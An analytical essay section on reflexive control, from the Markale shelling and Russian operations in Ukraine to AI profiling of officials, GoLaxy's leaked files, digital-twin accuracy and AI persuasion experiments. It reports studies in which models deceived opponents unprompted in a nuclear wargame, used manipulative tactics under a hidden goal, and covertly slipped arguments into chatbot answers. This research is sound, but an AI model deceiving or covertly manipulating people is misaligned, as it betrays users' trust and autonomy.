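On 28 August 1995 a mortar shell exploded outside the Markale market in Sarajevo, which Bosnian Serb forces were besieging. It killed at least 35 people and wounded at least 78. NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serbs the following night. Thomas opens his article with this case. He reports that Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of the UN force's Sarajevo sector, thought it an excellent example of reflexive control, in which someone had made the incident look a certain way to confuse decision-makers.

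In December 2007 the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found in the trial of General Dragomir Milošević that the Bosnian Serb army had fired the shell. Milošević had commanded the Serb corps around the city, and Demurenko testified for the defence. He accepted the investigators' measurements of the shell's direction and angle, but he had visited the possible firing positions along that line and concluded that stones, trees or steep slopes ruled out a mortar at each one.

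The judges thought Demurenko had searched too small an area. He had allowed for an error of ten to fifteen metres, but the bearing had a margin of error of about ten degrees, which is more than 500 metres to the side at a range of three kilometres. The judges called his answers on this point "vague and evasive". They also rejected the theory that someone had set off a shell on the spot. Richard Higgs, a prosecution witness, testified that this would have required a frame to hold the shell, of which investigators found no trace, and an extra charge that would have changed the shape of the crater.

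Demurenko's account has shifted. Thomas quotes him as saying that he denied only that the attack had happened as first reported, and did not deny the Serbs' guilt. In court he said that the shell could not have come from the Serb side. IWPR's *Milosevic Defence Tries to Raise Doubts About Sarajevo Massacre* reports that he admitted he had not established who fired it. He had also left his report in Russia, along with confidential UN papers he had taken home "as a souvenir".

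Demurenko testified again at the trial of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander. A prosecutor suggested that the shell could have come from any of 12 positions, of which Demurenko had visited six. According to Detektor's *Mladic Prosecutors Test Witness's Markale Claims* (2016), he replied that this changed nothing. He said he had aimed to "deny the lies" about Serb responsibility, but would have spoken openly if he had found a firing position on Serb territory.

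The ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Partially Affirms the Convictions against Dragomir Milošević* (2009) reports that the appeal judges overturned Milošević's conviction for ordering this attack because he was in Belgrade for medical treatment at the time. They did not re-examine who had fired, so the original finding on that stands. Anyone who repeats Thomas's example today should know about the trial judgment, which came three years after he published his article.

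Even on Demurenko's version, the shell may not have changed anyone's decision to bomb. He told the court that NATO had planned its air strikes in advance and was only waiting for a justification. If so, the shell mainly affected when the strikes began.

The trial record contains a better candidate for reflexive control, this one by the UN. David Harland, a UN official, testified that on his advice General Rupert Smith told the press it was unclear who had fired the shell. This was deliberately misleading. Smith was about to call for air strikes and wanted time to get UN staff out of Serb-held territory without alerting the Serbs. Few other cases include a planner's sworn account of both the message and the response he wanted. But the statement probably did not fool the Serb commanders, since Smith also told Mladić directly, before the bombing began, that the shells had come from Serb territory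 "beyond reasonable doubt".

### Ukraine since 2014

In 2014 soldiers without insignia seized Crimea for Russia, and Russian units then fought alongside separatists in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine while Moscow denied taking part. *Putin's Information Warfare in Ukraine*, by Maria Snegovaya for the Institute for the Study of War, attributes the West's limited response to reflexive control. Moscow hid its forces and its aims, made its actions look legal, and reminded other countries of its nuclear weapons. Its denials also let it pose as an interested power rather than a party to the war.

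These messages plainly reached Western leaders, but there is little evidence of a plan to influence a particular decision. Western analysts have mostly inferred such a plan from Russian military writing. The NATO Defense College, for instance, published a paper in which reflexive control and the Soviet theory of deep operations combine to produce a "disguised blitzkrieg impact". Many others cited a "Gerasimov doctrine", named after the chief of the Russian general staff. Mark Galeotti, the British analyst who coined the name, later apologised and wrote that no such doctrine existed. He thought Russia broadly aimed to distract and demoralise its opponents, and that many competing officials and hangers-on pursued this aim opportunistically. Such efforts can do a lot of harm even if no one planned to influence a specific decision.

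Snegovaya's own account weakens the comparison further. She says Moscow persuaded Western leaders to stay on the sidelines, which they "mostly wanted to do in the first place". She calls the results mixed. The West did not intervene materially, but neither the public nor the elites changed their minds about what Russia had done, and Moscow did not turn its advantage into lasting success on the ground.

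**Nuclear threats and arms deliveries.** Since 2022 Russia has repeatedly warned that some kinds of Western military aid to Ukraine would cross a "red line". The intended decision is easy to identify because the threats are public and are about the aid itself. Ralf Wadenstrom, in an essay on Russian self-deception, argues that support continued but that fear of escalation affected how and when it arrived, and with what restrictions. The Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press makes stronger claims in its headlines, crediting a "reflexive control campaign" with delaying Tomahawk missiles in one and blaming "Russian nuclear mind games" for killing Ukraine's victory plan in another.

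The threats probably had some effect, but it is hard to separate from other causes of delay, such as small stockpiles, training and domestic politics. A cautious president would also worry about Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads even if its leaders never mentioned them. To estimate how much longer Ukraine waited because of the threats, one could compare the wait for weapons that Russia had specifically warned about with the wait for weapons of similar cost and complexity that it had not warned about. Wadenstrom does not make this comparison.

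Even a clear effect might only show that deterrence works, meaning that a government holds back because it fears what the other side has openly threatened to do. To call this reflexive control, an analyst would need evidence that Moscow had worked out how particular leaders would reason about the threat and had shaped it accordingly.

**The invasion of February 2022.** Jelmar de Kievit, writing in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, examines Russia's preparations one measure at a time. This is fairer than a single verdict on the whole campaign, because some measures seem to have worked and others clearly did not.

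| What Russia did | The decision it apparently wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State media called President Volodymyr Zelensky a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet | People in southern Ukraine welcome Russian troops | Residents dug trenches and reported on Russian movements |
| Vladimir Putin published an essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians | Ukrainians decline to defend their country | The army turned volunteers away because it lacked weapons |
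| Putin and Russian generals appealed to Ukrainian officers, and automated accounts texted lower ranks | The army overthrows the government or stands aside | The army fought |
| Russia passed off its build-up as exercises and sent landing ships openly to the Black Sea | Ukraine concentrates on the Donbas and neglects Kyiv | Ukraine's best units were near the Donbas, and Russians outnumbered defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one |

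The Donbas measures are the most interesting, because Ukraine's generals did what Russia wanted. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years, so its best units had an obvious reason to be there already, which makes *q* in the earlier formula high.

The landing ships are also ambiguous evidence. De Kievit notes that some experts thought Russia should have moved the troops to Crimea overland, where fewer people would have seen them. He concludes that Russia wanted the troops to be seen. He may be right, but the ships could only go by sea, and Russia may have put the troops on board because it was convenient.

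De Kievit also counts two cyberattacks as reflexive control. One cut a satellite link that the Ukrainian army used for communications, though Starlink replaced it within two days. The other wiped data from government computers. He classifies both as "disruption", a technique he added to Komov's list. The attacks made it harder for Ukrainian commanders to decide anything, but it is hard to see which decision they were meant to produce. Lefebvre's "destructive" category would cover both these attacks and the bombing of a headquarters.

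### Can the theory be tested?

*El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, by the Spanish researcher Aitor Saíz Lasheras (2025), is the most thorough attack on this literature. He argues that Western writers have lumped reflexive control together with the "Gerasimov doctrine", "hybrid war" and "non-linear" war, though he thinks "non-linear" means nothing outside mathematics. In his view, reflexive control is a modelling tool similar to game theory that suits limited situations with few players. He argues that across a whole society, tiny initial differences would lead to very different results, so nobody could expect to produce a specific decision. He lists several scholars who deny that Russia used reflexive control in Crimea.

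His article has its own slant, and at one point he calls the 2014 change of power in Kyiv a coup. His argument from complexity also proves less than he wants, because a general deciding where to station a brigade faces a limited situation, even in the middle of a large war. But he is right that the Russian debate on hybrid war hardly mentions Lefebvre's theory, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the two are connected.

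One response to that silence shows how the theory can become impossible to disprove. Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela, whom Saíz Lasheras quotes, suggested in 2020 that the Russian debate might itself be a form of strategic deception, though they conceded that this would be difficult to prove. By that reasoning, Russia's use of reflexive control is confirmed whether its officers write about it or stop writing about it. Saíz Lasheras answers by citing the historian Raymond Garthoff, who remarked that the Soviets could not risk misleading their own officers just to mislead foreigners.

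Sceptics also charge that analysts wait for an outcome that suits Moscow and then call it reflexive control. King's thesis is open to this charge because King maintains that Russian disinformation has in most cases "essentially achieved" control over opponents. Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) discuss the same problem in *Russian reflexive control*, a report for Canada's defence research agency. In a passage that Saíz Lasheras reproduces, they warn that success is easy to overestimate and that separate activities can be mistaken for parts of one coordinated campaign. They thought real operations were complex and fragile, and fairly easy to counter once the target knew about them.

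*Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism*, a book on digital diplomacy, describes similar claims about Russian interference as "informed speculation" because there is no credible framework to validate them. It then turns to reflexive control for one. The theory can help an investigator decide what to look for, but a case that fits its categories is only a possible example of reflexive control until someone has checked the evidence.

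Defenders of the theory have a good reply to the objection that Western leaders were already inclined to stay out of Ukraine. Lefebvre's successors recommended using existing leanings, and it would be foolish to push against them. A small push can also decide the matter for someone who is wavering. Snegovaya says Moscow's techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia, so on her account the techniques needed those leanings to succeed.

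This reply answers the objection, but it also removes most of the evidence for the theory. The better a controller follows the advice, the higher *q* becomes and the less anyone can learn from the outcome. If there was a 90% chance that Western governments would stay out in any case, the fact that they stayed out is almost no evidence about whether Moscow's messages worked.

That makes reflexive control hard to test on a single broad outcome, but it can be tested in other ways. An existing leaning may explain why a government stayed out of a war, but not why it delayed one weapon rather than another or why a general moved a unit on a particular day. Investigators can examine such details, especially once archives open, as they did for SDI. They can also compare targets with similar leanings who received different messages. Snegovaya's claim about determined leaders can be tested too, if someone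 judges the leaders' determination before seeing what they do.

The theory becomes untestable if analysts change their account of the intended decision after seeing the outcome. If Moscow wanted the West to send no weapons, the weapons that arrived count against its success. An analyst who then claims that the real aim was to delay them needs evidence that Moscow had this aim beforehand.

### When it works and when it rebounds

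The most convincing successes have involved a few commanders who only had to keep believing what they already believed. Wadenstrom's example is Operation Bagration, the Soviet offensive in Belarus in the summer of 1944. The Germans expected the main attack further south. The Soviets hid their build-up in Belarus and left large armoured forces in Ukraine, where they continued to worry the Germans, and the German leadership kept much of its mobile reserve in the south. This was twenty years before Lefebvre's theory, and the Germans might have kept their reserves there without the deception. Still, the Soviets had a clear purpose, and the Germans had a specific decision to make about where to put their forces.

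The Donbas measures of 2022 resemble Bagration in that the target had only to stay put. Nobody had to admit a mistake or persuade a sceptical colleague, and organisations often do nothing anyway. The measures that failed in 2022 could have worked only if large numbers of Ukrainians had changed their minds about their own country and then acted on it at great personal risk. The cases suggest, if they support any rule, that reflexive control is better at prolonging a mistake than at creating one. The cases are few, though, and people who write about deception seldom collect the attempts that nobody noticed.

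Steering a decision also helps less if the rest of the plan is bad. Russia had its twelve-to-one advantage around Kyiv but did not take the city. Its planners had counted on landing troops at Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, and on the government falling or fleeing. Ukrainian forces kept the transport planes from landing, and the government stayed. De Kievit points to a bloodstained vest found in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. It belonged to a member of the OMON riot police, who were supposed to control crowds after Kyiv fell.

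Russia's leaders misjudged Ukraine partly because of what their own side told them. *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness*, from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes its analysts Jack Watling, Oleksandr Danylyuk and Nick Reynolds, who found a "systemic problem" of Russian services overreporting their successes. Intelligence officers had told their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion. Wadenstrom compares this with *pripiski*, the Soviet habit of padding production figures. In Soviet Uzbekistan, officials reported cotton that nobody had grown, and planners elsewhere relied on the numbers.

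The Kremlin could have formed a false picture of its influence in Ukraine without anyone using reflexive control on it. An officer who exaggerates the strength of a network probably wants money or promotion, and may have no view about whether to invade. Wadenstrom admits that it is hard to establish exactly how the false picture arose, and Putin may have preferred reports that confirmed what he already thought. But the arrangement was dangerous in itself, because the service that received the money to build influence in Ukraine also reported on how much influence it had. Moscow therefore relied for warnings on the people who had the most to lose by giving them.

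## Using AI to predict how an official will decide

A controller has to predict how the target will interpret a message, and for most of the theory's history this took specialists. Druzhinin and Kontorov asked for personal knowledge of enemy leaders, which no manual contains. Teams of CIA analysts combed through public information and spies' reports to write profiles for predicting how foreign leaders would behave, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). An agency can assign such a team to a president, but hardly to every deputy minister who might matter one day.

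The alternative was to describe many people crudely. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist now at Vanderbilt University, recalls in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that a decade ago he sorted people into clusters by region, race, politics and income, and that 10 or 20 variables were "considered good enough". Such clusters can't predict how one committee member will react to one report, though they may help a campaign place advertisements.

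### What AI makes cheaper

Software can now collect an official's speeches, votes, interviews and posts, and a language model can summarise them as a profile, even if the controller doesn't read the official's language. The model can then use the profile to answer questions as that official, so the controller can test several messages before sending one to the real official. A team of analysts could also guess how a minister would react to a draft, but they would need weeks to assess 50 drafts.

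By January 2025, the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as a tool the CIA had deployed cheaply and quickly. The Star's report has no figures on how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would. A controller who wants to steer a foreign leader could use the same chatbot as an analyst who wants to understand one, and both would need its answers to be accurate.

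### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed public evidence of a company profiling officials for influence work concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing firm founded in 2010 by a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a colleague sent Goldstein a link to 399 pages of the firm's internal documents, which a disgruntled employee had apparently leaked. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, later released them in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are limited evidence of what the firm can do today.

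The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that GoLaxy collected 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat, tens of millions of items from Weibo, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The firm used this material to build and refine profiles of individuals.

Goldstein and Benson's essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. According to the Times, the 117 included former members, and all those named in the papers were Republicans. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab instead describes a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members, according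 to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Because 117 appears in both accounts, someone may have confused a count of members with the number of the Congress. The Times found nothing in the papers to show how detailed the American profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them.

GoLaxy's files on Taiwan are more informative. The firm had 170 detailed profiles of politicians, including President William Lai, listing their party, career, birthplace, residence, education and religion, with a short biography. A linked database recorded each party's "attitude toward China". GoLaxy also planned to sort people in the news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective ones, with at least 1,000 in each group. These files would help someone find a wavering legislator, but they are closer to a directory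 of politicians than to a model of anyone's filter, because you can't tell which evidence a person trusts from their birthplace and party.

The papers describe some real operations, but these all targeted public opinion rather than a particular official's decision. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, apparently with little effect. It identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong and pushed messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters.

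The evidence for simulated people is weaker. One project outlined at least 100 virtual personas that would imitate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences. Goldstein and Benson describe personas that adapt to the individual they are talking to, but acknowledge that the documents contain no specific examples of such conversations. The Times could not tell whether GoLaxy had used its "GoPro" propaganda system to generate and distribute messages automatically in Taiwan. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese industry for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) concludes that fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing.

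GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or psychological profiling tools, or had done any work related to Hong Kong or to elections. It said its products were "mainly based on open-source data, without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That does not rule out collecting data on officials along with everyone else. The claim about open-source data is also hard to reconcile with Doublethink Lab's finding that the firm held about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. GoLaxy removed references to its government work from its website after the Times asked for comment.

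There are still reasons to be sceptical of the papers. Axios reporters could not independently verify them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*), although former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had confirmed the firm's partnerships with Chinese intelligence and security bodies. Some of the papers are pitches, apparently written for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a firm seeking money has the same reason to exaggerate as the Russian officers who reported a network of agents in Ukraine. Overall, the papers are good evidence that GoLaxy collected data on officials and sorted them by their politics, but weak evidence that it could simulate anyone. They contain no evidence that it ever predicted an official's decision.

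### How accurately models predict real people

Predictions about legislators are the easiest to test, because their votes are public. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) applied machine learning to more than five million voting records from five countries and predicted individual votes with up to 85% precision. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used a language model without showing it examples of past votes. The model scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

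These scores are less impressive than they look, because members of most parliaments usually vote with their party. Predicting that every member will do so might work about as well. Correctly predicting a party-line vote is also of little use to a controller, because the legislator would have cast that vote anyway.

Central bankers look even more predictable. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, had several AI agents play members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, study economic data, debate and vote. The system predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, or 15 out of 16, given eight scheduled meetings a year. That is better than always predicting a repeat of the previous decision, which would have been right ten times. But this committee publishes its members' own interest-rate forecasts, which few cabinets do, and the score is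 for predicting the committee's decision rather than any one member's vote.

Researchers have tested models of individuals mostly on ordinary people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and a language model used the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person. People don't always answer consistently, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency. A score of 1 means the model matched the person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the interview-based models scored 0.83. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the interviews added only 0.09. On economic games, which test choices instead of stated opinions,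 the interview-based models scored only 0.66.

A larger set of answers doesn't solve the problem. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes "digital twins", models of particular people, each based on more than 500 of that person's answers. The twins predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the human retest benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested, such as people choosing differently when a question is worded differently. The second result matters more to a controller, who needs to predict how a message will change the target's decision.

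A high average score may not even show that a model's predictions are specific to the individual. If 70% of people would answer "yes", a model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 70% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to what people in general would answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) warns of an "illusion of personalization".

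*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well six language models could predict Brazilians' choices between policies from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. After further training on this task, the models beat a rule based on each person's stated political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons, in one case by 15 percentage points. That rule is easy to beat, though, because it can't distinguish between two proposals from the same candidate.

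The most discouraging result for predicting decisions comes from the test that most resembles an official's work. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, most of which offered three or four courses of action. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Picking the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time.

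Su and colleagues then had a second AI model look for the cause of the errors. For 85% of those on the multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives. A stronger model would probably not predict these choices much better, because the transcripts lack the evidence it would need. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, raising its success rate from about 33% to 54%.

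Officials may be easier to predict than these volunteers, because many have years of recorded decisions. Su and colleagues cite other work in which models did better when given years of a person's public comments. But 46 people is a small sample, and nobody has run the equivalent test on ministers.

Groups seem no easier to predict. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as teams of US business students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round. In the second, after the teams had learned and discussed the results of the first, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each menu had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

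### AI leaders in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how well models read each other. He had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale hidden from the models, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 points and strategic nuclear war at 1,000.

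The models often deceived each other without being told to. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had signaled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern may come from sorting turns by the action taken, since an unusually aggressive action is more likely to exceed the signal before it. Still, Claude's opponents could see its record but failed to adapt.

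Their forecasts were decent on average:

| Model | Average error (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

The rare large forecasting errors had the worst consequences. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

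A profile based on past behaviour can therefore fail when the stakes rise, which is when a controller would most want to use it. But Payne ran few games, and each deadline had its own scenario, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The models were also predicting other models. Payne cites an earlier war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

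Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and never made even a symbolic concession. Yet in Solopova and colleagues' exercises, models from the same three companies explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. The set-up of a simulation can evidently affect the models' behaviour a great deal, so a controller who sees a virtual minister turn hawkish can't easily tell whether the minister's profile or the wording of the scenario caused it.

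Newer studies treat the comparison between models and humans differently. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not try to show that models behave like human decision-makers. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play out a crisis over Greenland and compares their actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This comparison is a better check than judging whether the dialogue sounds right, but it tests behaviour in general, not how well a model simulates a particular leader.

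### Why a convincing simulation can be wrong

A simulation of an official is only as useful as its predictions are accurate. A simulated minister who speaks in the right style, cites the right grievances and gives sensible reasons may still predict the real minister's decisions no better than chance. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls convincing dialogue "a weak substitute for predictive accuracy". In its harder test, models receive only evidence from before a policy decision, and the researchers score their predictions against what happened afterwards.

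A model has little data on how officials decide in private. Staff write many of an official's speeches, and they write them for an audience. The memo that changed the official's mind, the options they rejected and the doubts they voiced in a closed meeting may stay secret for decades. A model trained on the public record learns how the official behaves in public, which may be a poor guide to how they decide in private. An intelligence service with well-placed spies could fill some of these gaps, but it would have to pay for the spies as well as the model.

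Advisers make an official's decisions harder to predict. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts a minister's initial inclination on yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, but advisers change the minister's mind 30% of the time, regardless of whether the simulation was right. The simulation then predicts the actual decision only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Simulating the advisers too might help, but that requires a profile of each one, and there is less public information about most of them than about the minister.

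A controller also rarely finds out how accurate the simulation is. Predictions of parliamentary votes can be checked the same day, but the outcome of a private decision may never become public. Even with perfect records, a controller would need about 40 predictions to reliably distinguish a simulation that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss, and few ministers make that many comparable decisions before they change jobs.

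Choosing the best of many messages tried on a simulated target adds a further error, because the message with the best result will often be the one whose effect the simulation overestimates most. The best result becomes less trustworthy as the controller tries more drafts, and simulation is attractive because it lets the controller try many quickly.

None of this fully protects officials. A controller who can approach thousands of people with little effort doesn't need to be right about each of them, as long as the failures go unnoticed. A good team of analysts probably still knows more about a head of government than a chatbot with a profile does. AI makes a bigger difference with junior officials, committee staff and local politicians, because nobody had time to study them before and even a rough profile is more than a controller used to have.

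## Using AI to persuade or impersonate

A controller who has chosen an official and worked out what might sway them still has to get them to take a message seriously. AI can help by arguing with the official in conversation or by imitating someone the official trusts. Researchers have tested AI's arguments on tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them members of the public. The evidence on impersonating officials comes mostly from news reports of attempts that somebody noticed.

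### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence that AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted about something other than politics.

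AI moved participants about 13 points towards the position it argued for, further than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

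All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

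AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When restricted to roughly the debaters' length and speed, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, but the claims themselves may not have been the cause, since long, rapid messages also leave people less time to think of objections.

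Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A one-sided selection of true facts should therefore persuade an official about as well as lies would, and the official's staff could check every fact without finding anything wrong.

In the fourth experiment, each participant had a conversation about the charity Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

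These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. Such fading would matter to a controller who wants a negotiator to hold a position for a year, but hardly to one who needs a legislator's vote tomorrow.

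### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic. An official is more likely to use a chatbot for ordinary work, and someone who controlled the chatbot could have it slip arguments into its answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach on voters.

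Researchers built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it regularly. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

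The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect of covert persuasion on such a vote could be zero.

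One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had tried to create more opportunities. Five weeks in, only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

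Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Participants who did hear the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after the open conversation. Those whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert conversations also contained less text about basic income, a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open one.

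The comparison is probably biased in favor of the open conversation, because its participants gave their views immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks before. Among those in the covert group who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall covert figure. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not randomly assign who had such an opening.

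People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to raise political topics more often or argue harder to have a larger effect, and that either change would make the persuasion easier to detect.

A chatbot might have far more opportunities to persuade an official than to persuade a voter, because a civil servant who works on welfare policy could ask about basic income every day, while a voter may never mention it. But the civil servant would also know the subject well enough to notice a slanted answer, and more opportunities did not produce a larger effect among the voters.

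### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Because persuasion includes honest argument, researchers studying manipulation have to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people as well as how often its attempts change their minds or behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers call these "propensity" and "efficacy". A model that threatens users, flatters them and invents deadlines in every reply has a high propensity, but it might not convince anyone.

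*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health. Participants gave an initial view, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave a final view and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing part of a small bonus.

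The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Having a goal was therefore sometimes enough for the model to use manipulative tactics.

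Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably work better. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of four measures of success, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investment, the instruction to manipulate helped only to strengthen views people already held or leaned towards. On health, the instruction led more people to reverse their views, but the version with only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. Overall, the model was most effective on investment and least on health.

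Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to adopt the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

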